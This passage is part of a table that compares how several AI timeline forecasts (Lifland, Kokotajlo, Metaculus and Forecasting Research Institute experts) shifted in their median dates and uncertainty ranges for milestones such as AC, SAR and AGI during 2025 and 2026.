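| Lifland, AC, December 2025 to August 2026 | About 2.5 years earlier | Narrowed by about 14 years, perhaps partly because the forecast excluded slowdowns |
| Kokotajlo, AC, December 2025 to August 2026 | About two years earlier | Unclear, though he reported slightly more confidence in August |
| Kokotajlo, SAR, August to November 2026 | At least one year earlier | Probability concentrated in 2027; the late end is unclear |
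| Lifland, SAR, August to November 2026 | About three years earlier | Probability concentrated in 2027; the late end is unclear |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI, 2025 to July 2026 | About nine months later | Unclear; the earliest dates had passed |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, AGI, spring 2026 | No comparison | 26 years for the middle half, with no comparison over time |
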